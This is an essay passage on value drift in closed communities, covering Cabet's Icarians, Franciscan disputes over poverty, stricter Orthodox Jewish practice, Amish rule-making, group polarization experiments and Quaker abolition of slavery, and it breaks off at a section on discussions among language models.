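Étienne Cabet, a French lawyer and politician, described an imaginary communist country in his novel *Voyage en Icarie* and claimed about half a million followers. Bureau of Public Secrets' *Communalism* recounts what happened when some of them tried to build it. Its tone toward Cabet is scornful, so its record of votes and dates is more trustworthy than its judgments of his character.

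In 1849 Cabet set out with 280 people for Nauvoo, Illinois, a town the Mormons had abandoned. His followers had accepted him as dictator for ten years, but in 1850 he decided that they were ready to govern themselves. The new constitution created an elected president and a board, and allowed revisions each March. Members elected Cabet president every year until December 1855, when he proposed rewriting the constitution so that the president could appoint the directors and all the committees.

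Members rebelled, partly because it was not March, and elected another president in February. He soon resigned, and Cabet came back for a year under the old rules. Cabet had already forbidden alcohol, and now he wanted to ban tobacco and enforce his own ideas about diet and sex. That summer he lost his majority on the board, work stopped, and members fought in the streets. On August 13, 1856, the board cut off food to the strikers, on the principle that those who did not work should not eat. Cabet's side asked the state legislature to revoke the community's charter, and the majority voted to expel Cabet and his supporters. He reached St. Louis with 170 followers and died a week later.

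The majority had defended Cabet's own constitution against him. Weber expects followers to desert a leader who brings them no benefits, but Nauvoo was doing fairly well in 1855 and its deficit was shrinking. His distinction between personal and legal authority explains the revolt better. Cabet had exchanged personal authority for legal authority in 1850, and five years later members would not let him reverse the change. Michels wrote that laws meant to restrain leaders end up weaker themselves, without weakening the leaders. The opposite happened at Nauvoo, perhaps because about 420 people who shared a dining room could watch their president closely.

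Cabet remained influential after his expulsion. The majority came to regret expelling him and read aloud from his works at meetings, as Christians read from the Gospels. The loyalists in St. Louis kept his bans on alcohol and tobacco, but then split over whether to keep his dictatorship as well. Forty-two democrats left, including most of the skilled workers, and by 1864 only fifteen adults remained.

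The Nauvoo group moved to Iowa, where it had 75 members in 1876. The older members, who had come with Cabet, defended private garden plots and small workshops and wanted to keep membership small. The younger members wanted complete communism in production and as many new members as the colony could support. Many of them had fled France after the government crushed the Paris Commune, the revolutionary city government of 1871. The younger members went to court and got the charter revoked on the technicality that the colony had registered as an agricultural cooperative but also manufactured goods.

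In 1879 the younger group adopted a new charter that gave women the vote and declared the colony nonreligious. The group was closer than the elders to Cabet's views on property, but further from his views on religion and the role of women. It more than doubled its membership, borrowed too much and was collapsing by the autumn of 1881. The elders kept their French books and wooden shoes and carried on until about 1901, when the last of them sold the land, paid their debts and divided the remainder by length of service.

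### Founder, money or schooling?

Losing a founder does not seem to be enough to destroy a community's values. Oneida ended common property eighteen months after Noyes fled, but the Icarians kept a version of it for 45 years after Cabet's death, and the Shakers built theirs up after Lee died. In his introduction to Miller's collection, J. Gordon Melton argues that new religions seldom die because their founder does. He says they more often die because the public does not respond or because the founder organized the followers badly. These cases are subject to survivorship bias, however.

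Even at Oneida, younger members wanted exclusive marriage before Noyes left. His departure removed the main obstacle to that change, and it coincided with a failed succession and the threat of prosecution. Nobody can tell from this one case how long complex marriage would have lasted with a capable successor and no threat of prosecution.

Money is at best a partial explanation for the changes at Oneida. *Silverware, Sex, and Stirpicults* says the community was close to bankruptcy, but *Oneida Colony* puts its assets at more than $550,000 when it gave up communism. A community can have both large assets and heavy debts, and the *Oneida Community Timeline* records that a new building stood unfinished in 1877 for lack of funds, so a shortage of cash is plausible. But the company prospered afterward, and lack of cash is no reason to give up complex marriage.

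The Icarians' worst quarrels came in better times and were not caused by economic trouble. Nauvoo broke up while its finances were improving, and the Iowa colony split after some twelve prosperous years that began when the Civil War raised the price of its crops. Economic trouble did end some of the groups after they had divided. Both halves of Nauvoo ran short of skilled workers and faced foreclosure, and the younger group in Iowa took on more debt than it could repay.

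The effect of outside schooling is the hardest to isolate. Oneida sent several young men to Yale, including Theodore, who lost much of his faith. Blaming Yale would require knowing whether young people who stayed home kept their faith, and graduates were not the only ones who demanded exclusive marriage. In Iowa, adult refugees who had read Proudhon and Marx brought new ideas, so recruitment changed the colony more than its school did.

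Having children may matter more than any of these. At Oneida, the people who wanted ordinary marriages were largely those who had grown up with complex marriage and never chosen it. The Shakers demanded more, but only of people who had agreed to it. The old Icarians also kept to their way of life while their children left. Amana does not fit this pattern. By 1932 most of its members had grown up there, yet common property had lasted two generations without a prophet.

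## Written rules: reinterpretation, strictness and splits

After Amana's last inspired leader died, the elders could consult only the messages that she and her predecessors had left. Many old communities end up with a founding text that nobody alive has the authority to rewrite. They can keep every word of it and still become laxer or stricter in following it, or divide over what it means.

### Francis forbids interpretation

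The Franciscans, or Friars Minor, begged and preached among ordinary townspeople, so they were never isolated. But they vowed to follow a written rule and argued about it for centuries. In the Rule of 1223, their founder, Francis of Assisi, told them to own nothing, not even a house, and to accept no money, directly or through someone else. He allowed each friar two tunics. Christianity Today's *Controversial Passages* (1994) reprints the instruction to go begging "as pilgrims and strangers in this world", and a passage in which Francis told friars to obey their superiors in everything that was not against their conscience or the Rule.

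Francis seems to have foreseen that his followers would explain these demands away. Shortly before he died in 1226, he dictated *The Testament of St Francis*, in which he recalled that the first friars had given all they had to the poor and been content with one patched tunic. He ordered the friars never to ask the papal court for letters of protection, even if people persecuted them. He also forbade them to add any gloss, or explanatory comment, to the Rule or the Testament.

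Francis of Assisi's instructions conflicted. He wrote that the Testament was not another rule, only a reminder and an exhortation, yet he gave strict commands in it. He also wished to be "a captive" in the hands of the order's head, which gave friars little encouragement to resist superiors who relaxed the Rule.

The order was growing quickly, and its leaders found the Testament an embarrassment. According to Fordham University's Medieval Sourcebook, friars could hardly preach and teach without the pope's protection, or train so many recruits unless theologians could say what the Rule meant. In 1230 the leaders asked Pope Gregory IX whether the Testament was binding.

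### Using without owning

Gregory IX said he knew what Francis intended, because he had known him well and had helped him with the Rule. In *Quo elongati*, he told the friars that they did not have to follow the Testament, because Francis had issued it without the consent of the friars, and especially of the ministers who governed them. He added that Francis could not bind his successor, because an equal has no authority over an equal.

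This argument would free later members from almost anything a founder commanded on his own authority. But it did not free the friars from the Rule, because every friar had promised to keep it. Gregory therefore had to interpret the Rule, although Francis had forbidden this.

The ban on money was the most awkward part, because the Rule also forbade intermediaries. Gregory allowed friars who needed something to direct a donor to an agent, who would pay the seller. Legally, the agent acted for the donor or the seller, so the friars had not received any money. He similarly held that the friars could own no property, even jointly, but could use books, equipment and other movable goods.

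Nicholas III gave the fullest answer to the question of who owned the goods in *Exiit qui seminat*, a ruling of 1279. He distinguished five relations between a person and a thing: ownership, possession, usufruct (the right to use another's property and take what it produces), a right of use, and "simple use of fact". Suppose a baker gives some friars a loaf. An owner could sell it, and someone with a right to use it could go to court if a neighbor took it. A friar with simple use of fact only eats it, with permission. People can live without the first four relations but not without the last, so friars could give up every property right and still eat.

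Like Pope Innocent IV before him, Nicholas assigned ownership of the friars' goods to the papacy unless the donor had kept it. Roman law did not allow use to be separated from ownership forever, because ownership would then be worthless to the owner. Nicholas argued that the papacy still benefited from its ownership, since lending to the poor earned a spiritual reward.

Nicholas also applied the new reasoning to everyday life. He let superiors allow a friar more than two tunics, and he exempted friars who studied or preached from manual labor, although Francis had wanted all friars to work. The Rule made the ministers and their deputies alone responsible for clothing the friars and caring for the sick, but Nicholas let them delegate these tasks. He argued that the order had been small when Francis wrote the Rule, and that Francis would not have wanted to impose an impossible burden. Endorsed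 change is usually defended this way, by appealing to what the founder would have accepted. Nicholas still forbade hoarding and required friars to use things moderately.

Nicholas then threatened to excommunicate anyone who interpreted his ruling beyond explaining its grammar and plain meaning. His settlement lasted 43 years, until another pope reopened the question, whereas Francis's ban on interpretation had lasted only four.

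### Poor in law or poor in practice

A friar could now own nothing and still live comfortably. The Provençal friar Peter John Olivi thought this missed the point of the vow. He wanted poverty to have material consequences, as Brunner (2006) explains in *Pope John XXII and the Franciscan Ideal of Absolute Poverty*. Olivi argued that the vow required friars to give up legal rights to property and also to practise *usus pauper*, or poor use, which meant restraint in food, clothing and housing.

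His opponents made the serious objection that nobody could say exactly where poor use ended. Everyone could recognize luxury and destitution, but most friars lived somewhere in between. Breaking a vow was a mortal sin, so if poor use was part of the vow, a friar who took a second blanket on a cold night might be risking his soul. The Dominicans, another order of preaching friars, avoided this problem by vowing obedience according to their rule instead of vowing to observe everything in it.

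The friars were soon arguing as much about who should decide as about blankets. Olivi believed the Rule was fundamentally the same as the gospel. He therefore thought friars had a duty to resist a superior who ordered them to live less poorly. Friars who agreed with him became known as Spirituals and their opponents as Conventuals. Some Spirituals held the convents of Narbonne and Béziers by force of arms.

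Pope Clement V tried to compromise after the Council of Vienne (1311–1312). He upheld many of the Spirituals' complaints about declining standards. But he limited the vow to the restrictions Francis had spelled out in the Rule, and refused to let either side call the other heretical.

His successor, John XXII, was less patient, and in October 1317 he ruled that superiors would decide how poor a friar's clothes had to be and whether a convent could store grain and wine. A friar who obeyed no longer had to worry about breaking a vague vow. But as the Spirituals saw it, the ruling gave the decision to the people they accused of abandoning poverty. Of 64 friars detained at Avignon, 25 refused to accept the ruling and went before an inquisitor. Four never gave in, and the authorities burned them at Marseille in May 1318.

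Both sides could claim to be faithful to Francis. The Spirituals could cite his poverty, his ban on glosses and his exception for conscience, while the Conventuals could cite his insistence on obedience and argue that an order would not last long if every friar judged his superiors. Francis had wanted both poverty and obedience, and had said little about what to do if they conflicted.

### A pope rejects the arrangement

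John had settled who decided how friars lived, and in December 1322 he attacked the legal arrangement under which the papacy owned the goods they used. According to Brunner, John argued that a lawgiver could repeal harmful laws, and that Nicholas's law had left the friars more anxious about material goods than orders that owned property in common. He also argued that the papacy owned the goods in name only, since the friars decided what happened to them. This was clearest with food, because a pope who owned a loaf that a friar ate could never get it back or earn anything from it. John concluded that nobody can separate use from ownership for things that people use up.

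The order's lawyer, Bonagratia of Bergamo, protested in January 1323, arguing that legal authorities disagreed about consumable goods and that the laws John cited did not deal with simple use of fact. He also denied that the friars worried about possessions more than other begging orders did. John imprisoned him for nearly a year, but then partly conceded in a revised ruling that kept papal ownership of churches, books and liturgical equipment. By his reasoning, the friars still owned their food and firewood.

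In November 1323, John XXII declared in *Cum inter nonnullos* that it was heretical to insist that Christ and his apostles had owned nothing, even in common. He argued that, according to Scripture, they had things and gave or sold some of them, and that these acts would have been unjust if they had no right to do so, which no Christian could say. The friars' defenders answered that earlier popes had settled the matter and that a pope could not undo a predecessor's definition of faith. John denied both claims in *Quia quorundam* in 1324. He added that an order is an imaginary person, which cannot actually eat or wear anything, so Gregory must have meant a legal right when he gave "the order" the use of goods.

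John's argument about food is strong, because it is hard to say what the owner of a half-eaten loaf still owns. His claim that using things without a right is unjust is weaker. A dinner guest has no legally enforceable right to the meal, but he does nothing unjust by eating it, because the host has invited him. Nicholas had said that the friars used things by permission. John could have answered that permission creates a kind of right, but then much of the dispute was about what the word "right" means.

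By now the two sides had switched positions. Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, had helped to suppress the Spirituals for disobedience, but he broke with Pope John to defend Franciscan poverty and took refuge with the emperor in Munich. John, who had crushed the Spirituals, was repeating some of their complaints about the order's hypocrisy and use of agents.

### The order divides

The device of 1230 eventually covered almost any property. In a 2017 journal issue from the Franciscans of Malta (OFM Malta), the friar Noel Muscat recounts that the whole order met at Assisi in 1430 to adopt stricter constitutions and avoid a split. The new head of the order swore to keep them but soon asked the pope to release him from his oath. That August, Pope Martin V let the Conventuals hold and use any kind of property through agents, as long as the papacy legally owned it.

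A reform movement, the Observants, wanted to follow the Rule more strictly. In 1446 Pope Eugene IV let them elect their own vicars. He also let Conventuals join the Observants but not the reverse, so the Conventuals could lose their strictest members to the Observants but could not take in the laxest Observants. In 1472 Pope Sixtus IV, a former head of the order, tried to cancel the Observants' autonomy. He dropped the plan after their vicar, Marco da Bologna, threw a copy of the Rule onto the floor of the meeting and called on Francis to defend it, since he himself could do no more.

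Leo X ended the contest in May 1517. He gave the office of minister general to the reformed friars, who were by then the majority, and merged their many groups into one. He forbade friars to insult one another with factional nicknames, on pain of excommunication, and banned new reforms that the order's leaders had not permitted. Despite the ban, another reform group, which became the Capuchins, appeared in 1525.

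None of this settled which branch was the original. In the Vatican's *Paucis ante* (1909), Pius X declared that neither the Conventuals nor the Observants had existed as a distinct body before 1517, so neither could claim to be older. Muscat argues that the order grew strong through its divisions. He belongs to one of the resulting branches and so has an interest in thinking this, but his view has some historical support. The Observants maintained a stricter way of life after the leadership had twice chosen property over reform, in 1430 and again in 1517, when it refused to give up its privileges. The split ended the order's unity but preserved more of the founder's poverty than the Conventuals would have.

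### Stricter than one's parents

Orthodox Jews also live by written law, but many of them have become stricter in recent generations. The historian Soloveitchik argued in *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994) that this happened as people learned religious practice from books instead of from their families.

For centuries, he says, Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, had two sources of religious law. One was the Talmud and the legal codes based on it. The other was "mimetic" tradition, which children absorbed by watching parents and neighbors. When the two conflicted, scholars often assumed the common practice was right and looked for a legal justification. The law forbids sorting on the Sabbath, for example, and separating fish from its bones looks very much like sorting. A nineteenth-century scholar who noticed this gave unconvincing reasons for allowing it.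 He presumably knew they were weak, but he could not believe millions of devout Jews had been breaking the Sabbath for two thousand years.

Custom could be stricter than the law. A traditional kosher kitchen has separate sinks, towels and cupboards for milk and meat, few of which the law requires. Generations of mothers added these separations and taught them to their daughters.

Soloveitchik's best evidence is the amount of unleavened bread, or matzah, that Jews eat on the first evening of Passover. They must eat a piece the size of an olive, and people knew how much this was because they had seen their parents eat it. In the mid-eighteenth century, scholars noticed that the customary amount did not match the measures of volume used elsewhere in Jewish law, and concluded that it should be roughly doubled. These scholars included some of the most famous Talmudists of modern times, but nobody,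 not even the most meticulous, changed how much they ate. Around 1940 Rabbi Yeshayahu Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, also called for about twice the usual amount. Within a decade his view was affecting ordinary practice, and it later became nearly standard among younger religious Jews.

The text and, in substance, the conclusion were the same in both centuries, so a better argument alone probably doesn't explain why people in the 1950s doubled their matzah. Their parents' practice had lost some of its authority. Soloveitchik traces the change to the late nineteenth century, when an influential code, the *Mishnah Berurah*, began to require that custom be defensible from written sources. Secular movements then disrupted Jewish life in eastern Europe, the Holocaust destroyed it, and survivors and emigrants came to live in countries where the old habits no longer seemed inevitable. Eleff,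 in *Response*, likewise describes reliance on texts as flourishing after the Holocaust, when people could no longer know from memory alone how things had been done.

Learning from books can make people stricter when the books record disagreements. Suppose the books give a strict and a lenient opinion on each of ten questions, and a family's customs happen to follow the strict one on five. A child who copies her parents will be strict about those five. If she has only the books and wants to be sure of doing right, she can be strict about all ten. As long as no strict ruling makes her break another, this satisfies every authority, because the lenient opinions permit her to do less but don't require it.

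### Objections to Soloveitchik

Readers summed up Soloveitchik's essay as an account of a shift from imitation to texts, and used that shift to explain changes ranging from stricter rulings to prayer without tears. According to The Jewish Press (2022), Soloveitchik insisted from the beginning that some of these interpretations were serious misunderstandings.

The rabbi and newspaper editor Hillel Goldberg questioned whether there had been a rupture. Goldberg (1997), in *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"*, pointed out that specialized books were multiplying in every field and that computers had made publishing far cheaper. This could explain much of the increase in religious manuals that Soloveitchik describes, but it does not explain the change in matzah, which began in the 1940s and 1950s, before cheap computers. A larger supply of books also does not explain why readers trusted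 them over their parents.

Goldberg is more persuasive when he disputes Soloveitchik's claim that even very religious Jews no longer experience God as a daily force in their lives. Soloveitchik based this partly on how people prayed in the congregations he visited. Goldberg objected that nobody can judge other people's inner lives this way, and that many people in Israel said they did experience God daily. In *Revisiting a "Rupture and Reconstruction" Response*, he adds that he now sees even more intense emotion in prayer, including tears, than he did in the 1990s. His evidence is also impressionistic, but it is enough to show that stricter practice need not come with a weaker experience of God.

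Woolf mentions in passing in *Response* that Soloveitchik's discussion leaves out Mizrahi Jews, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa. They would make a useful comparison because many of them also left places where religious life had been continuous and unselfconscious. If uprooting weakens custom and makes people stricter, it should have done so among them too.

Soloveitchik reports that the new strictness began among men whose parents and teachers nobody had ever suspected of negligence. These men were stricter than the people who raised them, which the departure of lax Jews cannot explain. Departures may also have made the community stricter on average, since it was much easier to stop being Orthodox in New York than in a Polish village.

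Whether this is drift depends on what counted as the founding value. If it was the written law, eating more matzah may be a correction. If it was the older standard, under which the practice of devout people was itself evidence of the law, it was a mistake to recalculate the size of the olive at all. John Henry Newman distinguished changing doctrines from the principles that govern them, and he might have been more troubled by the change in how the community decided what the law was than by the change in the amount of matzah.

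### The Amish consult one another

The Amish keep their most detailed rules largely unwritten. Each local congregation has its own *Ordnung*, a code that covers clothing, transport, farm equipment and much else. Twice a year, before communion, the ministers go over it and ask members whether they agree and are at peace with one another. If members seriously disagree, the congregation may put off communion until they have settled it.

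Congregations judge a new device mainly by what it would do to family and community life. Many keep telephones out of the house, where they might replace visits and interrupt meals, but allow one in a shed that several families share. Most Old Order Amish may hire a driver but not own a car. This rule resembles the Franciscan distinction between using and owning, and outsiders sometimes call it hypocrisy. But hiring a driver is expensive and inconvenient enough to limit how often people travel, so they still mostly work, worship and marry among neighbors they can reach by horse and buggy.

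This kind of deliberation has not kept the Amish united. They began with a split in 1693, when the Anabaptist leader Jakob Ammann demanded that members shun people the church had expelled, and other leaders refused to go as far. Shunning divided them again in the 1910s, when the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish of Ohio broke away, largely because they wanted to keep shunning people who had left for closely related churches. In the 1920s a Pennsylvania bishop, Moses Beachy, declined to shun such people, and the congregations that followed him soon accepted cars and electricity. The New Order Amish separated in the 1960s over the spiritual life of the church and the conduct of young people, and also came to allow more technology.

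The more conservative affiliations have generally kept a larger share of their children than the more permissive ones, so strictness does not seem to drive young people away. Strict rules may bind children more closely to the community, but leaving a strict group is also harder, because it means giving up more ties and learning more about the outside world. High retention is therefore weak evidence that the children have been persuaded.

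### Who can relax a rule, and who has to live with it

Fear of sinning led the Franciscans to relax their rule and Orthodox Jews to make theirs stricter. The friars had a pope with the authority to tell them they were not sinning, and their ministers, who had to house and train thousands of men, had practical reasons to ask him. Orthodox Jews consult rabbis, but no rabbi can decide for all of them, and someone who accepts a lenient ruling may still wonder about the strict one. A community is therefore more likely to relax a rule when its members recognize someone who can release them from it, and to make it stricter when nobody can and custom has lost its authority.

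Whether a dispute divides the group depends partly on whether people can follow both versions of a rule side by side. One guest at a Passover table can eat twice as much matzah as another without disturbing the meal. But the friars in a convent share a granary, so a friar who thinks it sinful to keep it full still eats from it. Shunning is even harder to leave to individual choice, because it loses its force if half the church will eat with the expelled man. A higher authority can delay a split but may not prevent it. Popes held the Franciscans together through more than two centuries of quarreling, whereas Amish congregations, which have no higher authority to impose unity, have sometimes divided within a few years.

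A community can keep an old rule for a long time without ossifying. The Amish, who sometimes look as if they merely stopped at a certain date, ask what each new device would do to the community and change the rule if they have to. That is deliberate preservation, at least where members can still give the reason for a rule and would notice if the rule stopped serving it. The Conventuals' property after 1430 looks more like ossification. They kept the words "own nothing", but the rule no longer made them poor because their agents could hold whatever they wanted.

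A Conventual could dispute this, because it assumes that the purpose of the Rule was material hardship. If Francis wanted the friars to own nothing because he believed Christ had owned nothing, then they had kept to his purpose by having no legal title to property, but they had lost it if he wanted them to live like pilgrims, who never know where the next meal will come from. His words support both readings. He wrote that God had revealed to him that he should live according to the gospel, and he told his followers to understand the Rule "simply and without gloss", but he did not say which purpose should prevail if the friars fulfilled only one.

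## What deliberation does to a closed group's values

The Amish go over their rules together twice a year, and kibbutz members debated each reform for about two years. Discussion can correct a community's mistakes, but it can also make its views more extreme than its reasons justify. In what is called group polarization, like-minded people tend to move further in the direction they already leaned after discussing an issue. For example, people who mildly favor plain dress before a discussion favor it strongly afterward.

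### Why like-minded groups move further

Psychologists have proposed two causes. One is a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a community's dress code and ten equally good ones against it. Eight members meet, each knowing three arguments for the code and one against, picked at random, so each starts with a lead of two in favor. If they all say everything they know, the group will hear on average 9.4 different arguments for the code and 5.7 against. The lead has grown from 2 to 3.7, so anyone who counts arguments will leave more convinced. This happens without anyone lying or giving in to pressure, even though a person who knew all twenty arguments would be undecided.

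Adding members can correct this. Forty members with the same leaning would together know nearly all twenty arguments, and the lead would shrink to about 0.15. But this works only if members are willing to speak and each argument is known to at least one of them. If only outsiders know five of the arguments against the code, the forty members will end up with ten arguments for it and five against, however long they talk.

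The other cause is that people want the group to think well of them. Some move toward whatever view seems to prevail. Others want to be a little better than average by the group's own standard. A woman who believes she dresses more plainly than her neighbors may discover at a meeting that they dress just as plainly, and give up her last ribbon. If several members do the same, the group's standard of plainness becomes stricter.

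Almost any founder would call it drift when members change their values to win approval. Change that comes from a lopsided pool of arguments is harder to classify, because members did respond to reasons, though only to some of them. Sunstein (2009), a legal scholar, argues that separation from outsiders makes the problem worse, because members can dismiss what outsiders know and think, so nothing interrupts the change as they keep talking.

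### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) report an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in groups with others from their own city. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

After deliberating, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities were significantly further apart. Members of each group also agreed with one another more. This increased agreement may matter more for a closed community, since it leaves fewer people to object at the next meeting.

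Nobody gave these groups balanced information, discussion rules or a moderator, so their discussions were much like ordinary talk among friends. They are therefore a poor test of what careful deliberation can do.

### Discussions with rules

In 2012, researchers in Finland tested like-minded groups under stricter conditions. They measured attitudes toward immigration on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive) and left out people near the middle. They then randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only answered questionnaires. The 207 people in the discussion groups heard a factual briefing and spent about four hours together, including lunch. Moderators read out rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views.

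Opponents of immigration who met only other opponents became more permissive, the opposite of the expected polarization. Their average score rose from 5.05 to about 5.7, and three weeks later it was 6.15. By then 11 of the 42 had moved to the permissive side. Opponents in mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters who met only other supporters did polarize slightly, becoming more permissive.

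Opponents in the control group, who stayed at home, also became more permissive, by 0.49 points, so the discussion may explain only about 0.2 points of the immediate 0.67-point rise among opponents in like-minded groups. Supporters in the control group became about half a point less permissive, so compared with them, supporters in like-minded groups polarized more than their own scores suggest. Some participants may also have given answers they thought respectable, although the questionnaires were anonymous. Still, the opponents in like-minded groups clearly did not become more extreme.

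Every group in that experiment had rules and a moderator, so the experiment could not show whether these made the difference. A second Finnish experiment varied them by having 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of the Swedish language in like-minded groups, some with rules and a facilitator and some without. The groups without them tended to polarize, and the rules reduced the effect. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* suggests that rules might be needed because people have little reason to examine critically what everyone in the room seems to agree with.

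The largest body of evidence comes from deliberative polls. Organizers invite a random sample of the public, send out balanced briefing materials, and alternate moderated small-group discussions with sessions in which participants question experts. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 such polls, with 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The group's average opinion moved toward the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Members' views became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually by very little, even though the average participant moved by a fifth of the whole scale.

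Luskin and colleagues think three features of the design matter most. Participants do not have to reach a joint decision. The organizers discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer, and nobody calls for a show of hands. Random assignment makes it likely that each group contains people who disagree. The researchers acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence of each feature's separate effect. The second Finnish experiment suggests that rules and a facilitator help even when a group is like-minded.

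One of the researchers, James Fishkin, devised the deliberative poll, so he has a stake in the result. The article also suggests that strong polarization is a sign that a discussion was not very deliberative. Someone who accepts this will hardly ever find good deliberation polarizing people, because they would count any such case as bad deliberation.

Most closed communities lack the features that seem to help. Members join because they agree, they usually have to settle on one rule for everybody, and they state their views in front of neighbors they see every day. The Finnish participants were strangers, and nobody had told them how their group leaned. The discussions in the experiments lasted only hours or days, and the Finnish follow-up came after three weeks. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether small shifts at each meeting would add up over generations, or whether members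 would run out of new arguments and stop changing their views.

A more extreme view is not always a worse one. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (2017), Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues object to the habit of treating polarization as suspicious and moderation as desirable. In their data from a Finnish experiment on immigration, the people who became more extreme and those who became more moderate had similar social, cognitive and emotional profiles. American Quakers at first tolerated slavery but eventually expelled slaveholders, a position that most of their neighbors would have called extreme.

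### Quakers and slavery

The Quakers, or Religious Society of Friends, are a Christian movement that began in seventeenth-century England under George Fox. They were never isolated. In Pennsylvania they traded with non-Quakers and ran the government for decades. But they disciplined their own members through a hierarchy of meetings. Local monthly meetings answered to quarterly meetings, which answered to a yearly meeting that made the rules. The yearly meeting in Philadelphia covered Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

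Quakers make decisions in their meetings without voting. Members speak until the clerk can write down a conclusion that those present accept as the "sense of the meeting". If substantial disagreement remains, the existing rule stays in place. A minority can therefore keep a rule more easily than it can change one, because change requires persuading nearly everyone.

Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, a history published in 1843, reprints the minutes on slavery. In Barbados in 1671, Fox asked Quaker slaveholders to treat slaves gently, to free them after a term of service, perhaps thirty years, and not to send them away empty-handed. A few years later his companion William Edmundson went further, asking Quakers in America which of them would agree to be a slave without hope of freedom.

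In 1688 German immigrants living near Germantown, outside Philadelphia, sent the yearly meeting a protest against buying and keeping slaves. The meeting declined to rule on the question because it affected so many other places. The protest then disappeared, and historians in 1843 feared it no longer existed, but it was later found.

In 1696 the yearly meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. Quakers in Chester, southwest of Philadelphia, wanted a stronger rule and asked for one in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. In 1715 the yearly meeting agreed that local meetings should deal with importers, but it also told members to "forbear judging or reflecting on one another", in public or in private, for keeping slaves. In 1716 it replied that Chester had proposed nothing new. It asked members not to buy newly imported slaves, mainly to avoid offending those who objected, and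 called this "only caution and not censure". The question did not come up again for more than ten years.

The Quakers who resisted giving up slavery were often powerful. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, leading Quakers such as James Logan and Isaac Norris continued to buy and own slaves. Benjamin Lay, who once kidnapped a Quaker youth to show what the slave trade did to African families, was unwelcome at the Philadelphia meeting. Enslaved people, who knew most about slavery, had no part in the decisions, so the pool of arguments was heavily lopsided.

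John Woolman had more success than Lay. In 1742 his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for a Black woman. He wrote it, but told his employer and the buyer that he thought slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity. He spent the following years trying to persuade other Quakers, and in 1754 he published an essay against slavery. That year the yearly meeting sent its members a letter, probably written by the teacher Anthony Benezet, which argued that anyone who buys a slave encourages more kidnapping. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Religious Society of Friends (Quakers)* says both men also warned that slavery tempted masters into sins such as haughtiness.

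In 1758 the yearly meeting finally penalized members who kept buying or selling slaves, barring them from business meetings and from contributing to the meeting's funds. Woolman and three others agreed to visit slaveholders and urge them to free the people they held. In 1774 the meeting made buying, selling or giving away a slave grounds for expulsion, unless the member put the wrong right. In 1776 it extended this to anyone who refused to free a slave. By then the visits had persuaded most slaveholding members to free the people they held. Philadelphia's monthly meeting expelled seven members in 1778 and one in 1779, and by 1783 it reported that none of its members owned slaves.

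### Did principle or circumstance move them?

Soderlund's *Quakers and Slavery* (1985) treats these events as a case study of how groups change their moral attitudes. The Quakers may have worked out what their founding values required, which would make this an example of endorsed change, or they may have adapted to circumstances and later explained the change as a matter of principle.

Edmundson's letter, the letter of 1754 and the minutes of 1758 and 1776, which together span a century, all appeal to the rule of treating others as one would want to be treated. Quakers who kept slaves for life had been ignoring the advice of Fox, their founder, from the start, so the ban partly restored what he had asked for. The Quakers also reached the ban by the procedure they had always used.

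Some members then acted on their conclusion by paying compensation. In 1778 a Quaker in New Garden, Pennsylvania, became uneasy about how his father had treated a man named Caesar. The father had kept Caesar as a slave for ten years of his adult life and freed him about sixteen years before. A committee of the local meeting worked out what Caesar had lost, subtracted a year for the cost of nursing him through smallpox, and awarded him £5 for each of the other nine years. The heirs who were present and of age agreed to pay. This suggests that they were doing more than adjusting to new circumstances, which would have given them little reason to calculate back wages.

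The timing is the best evidence for the other reading. Quakers had heard the main argument in the 1670s, but the yearly meeting did not penalize slave trading until 1758, in the middle of a war. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* recounts that fighting on the frontier had led Quakers to give up control of the provincial government two years earlier. The minute of 1758 mentions the war, and in it the meeting asked members to see the suffering around them as a judgment and to be thankful that no Quaker was known to have died or been captured. The ban of 1776 also came in wartime. American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* describes minutes from that September forbidding members to keep slaves or to take part in governments at war. People who had lost political power and were at odds with their neighbors may have cared less about offending rich slaveholders,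 though this is conjecture.

New England's yearly meeting made slaveholding grounds for expulsion five or six years before Philadelphia's did, without having lost a government and before the Revolutionary War began. The monthly meeting on Nantucket had declared in 1716 that it was wrong to buy slaves and keep them for life. So the events in Pennsylvania were not necessary for Quakers to reach this conclusion. But this comparison is only a partial check, because both regions corresponded with Quakers in London and so were not independent. In 1760 New England added a London warning against the slave trade to its rules.

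This looks like endorsed change that came very late. The founders' principles explain the direction of the change, and the wars and the loss of power help explain why Philadelphia acted when it did. The fullest record is the Quakers' own, which is a reason for caution. They published it partly to encourage slaveholders elsewhere to follow their example, so it covers patient reformers at length and includes little about the arguments on the other side.

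Deciding by the sense of the meeting let slaveholders delay the ban for most of a century, but it also kept the question open. Chester could resubmit a failed proposal, whereas a vote might have seemed to settle the matter. By the time the yearly meeting threatened to expel slaveholders, it had persuaded so many of them that it had to expel few. Outsiders also influenced the outcome. The protest of 1688 came from recent immigrants, whom a closed community would not have admitted, and the advice from London came from people with less to lose.

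### Discussions among language models

Researchers can now run thousands of discussions among large language models and watch how their positions change. The models in these experiments answer one another, rather than passing a text along as in the chains described earlier.

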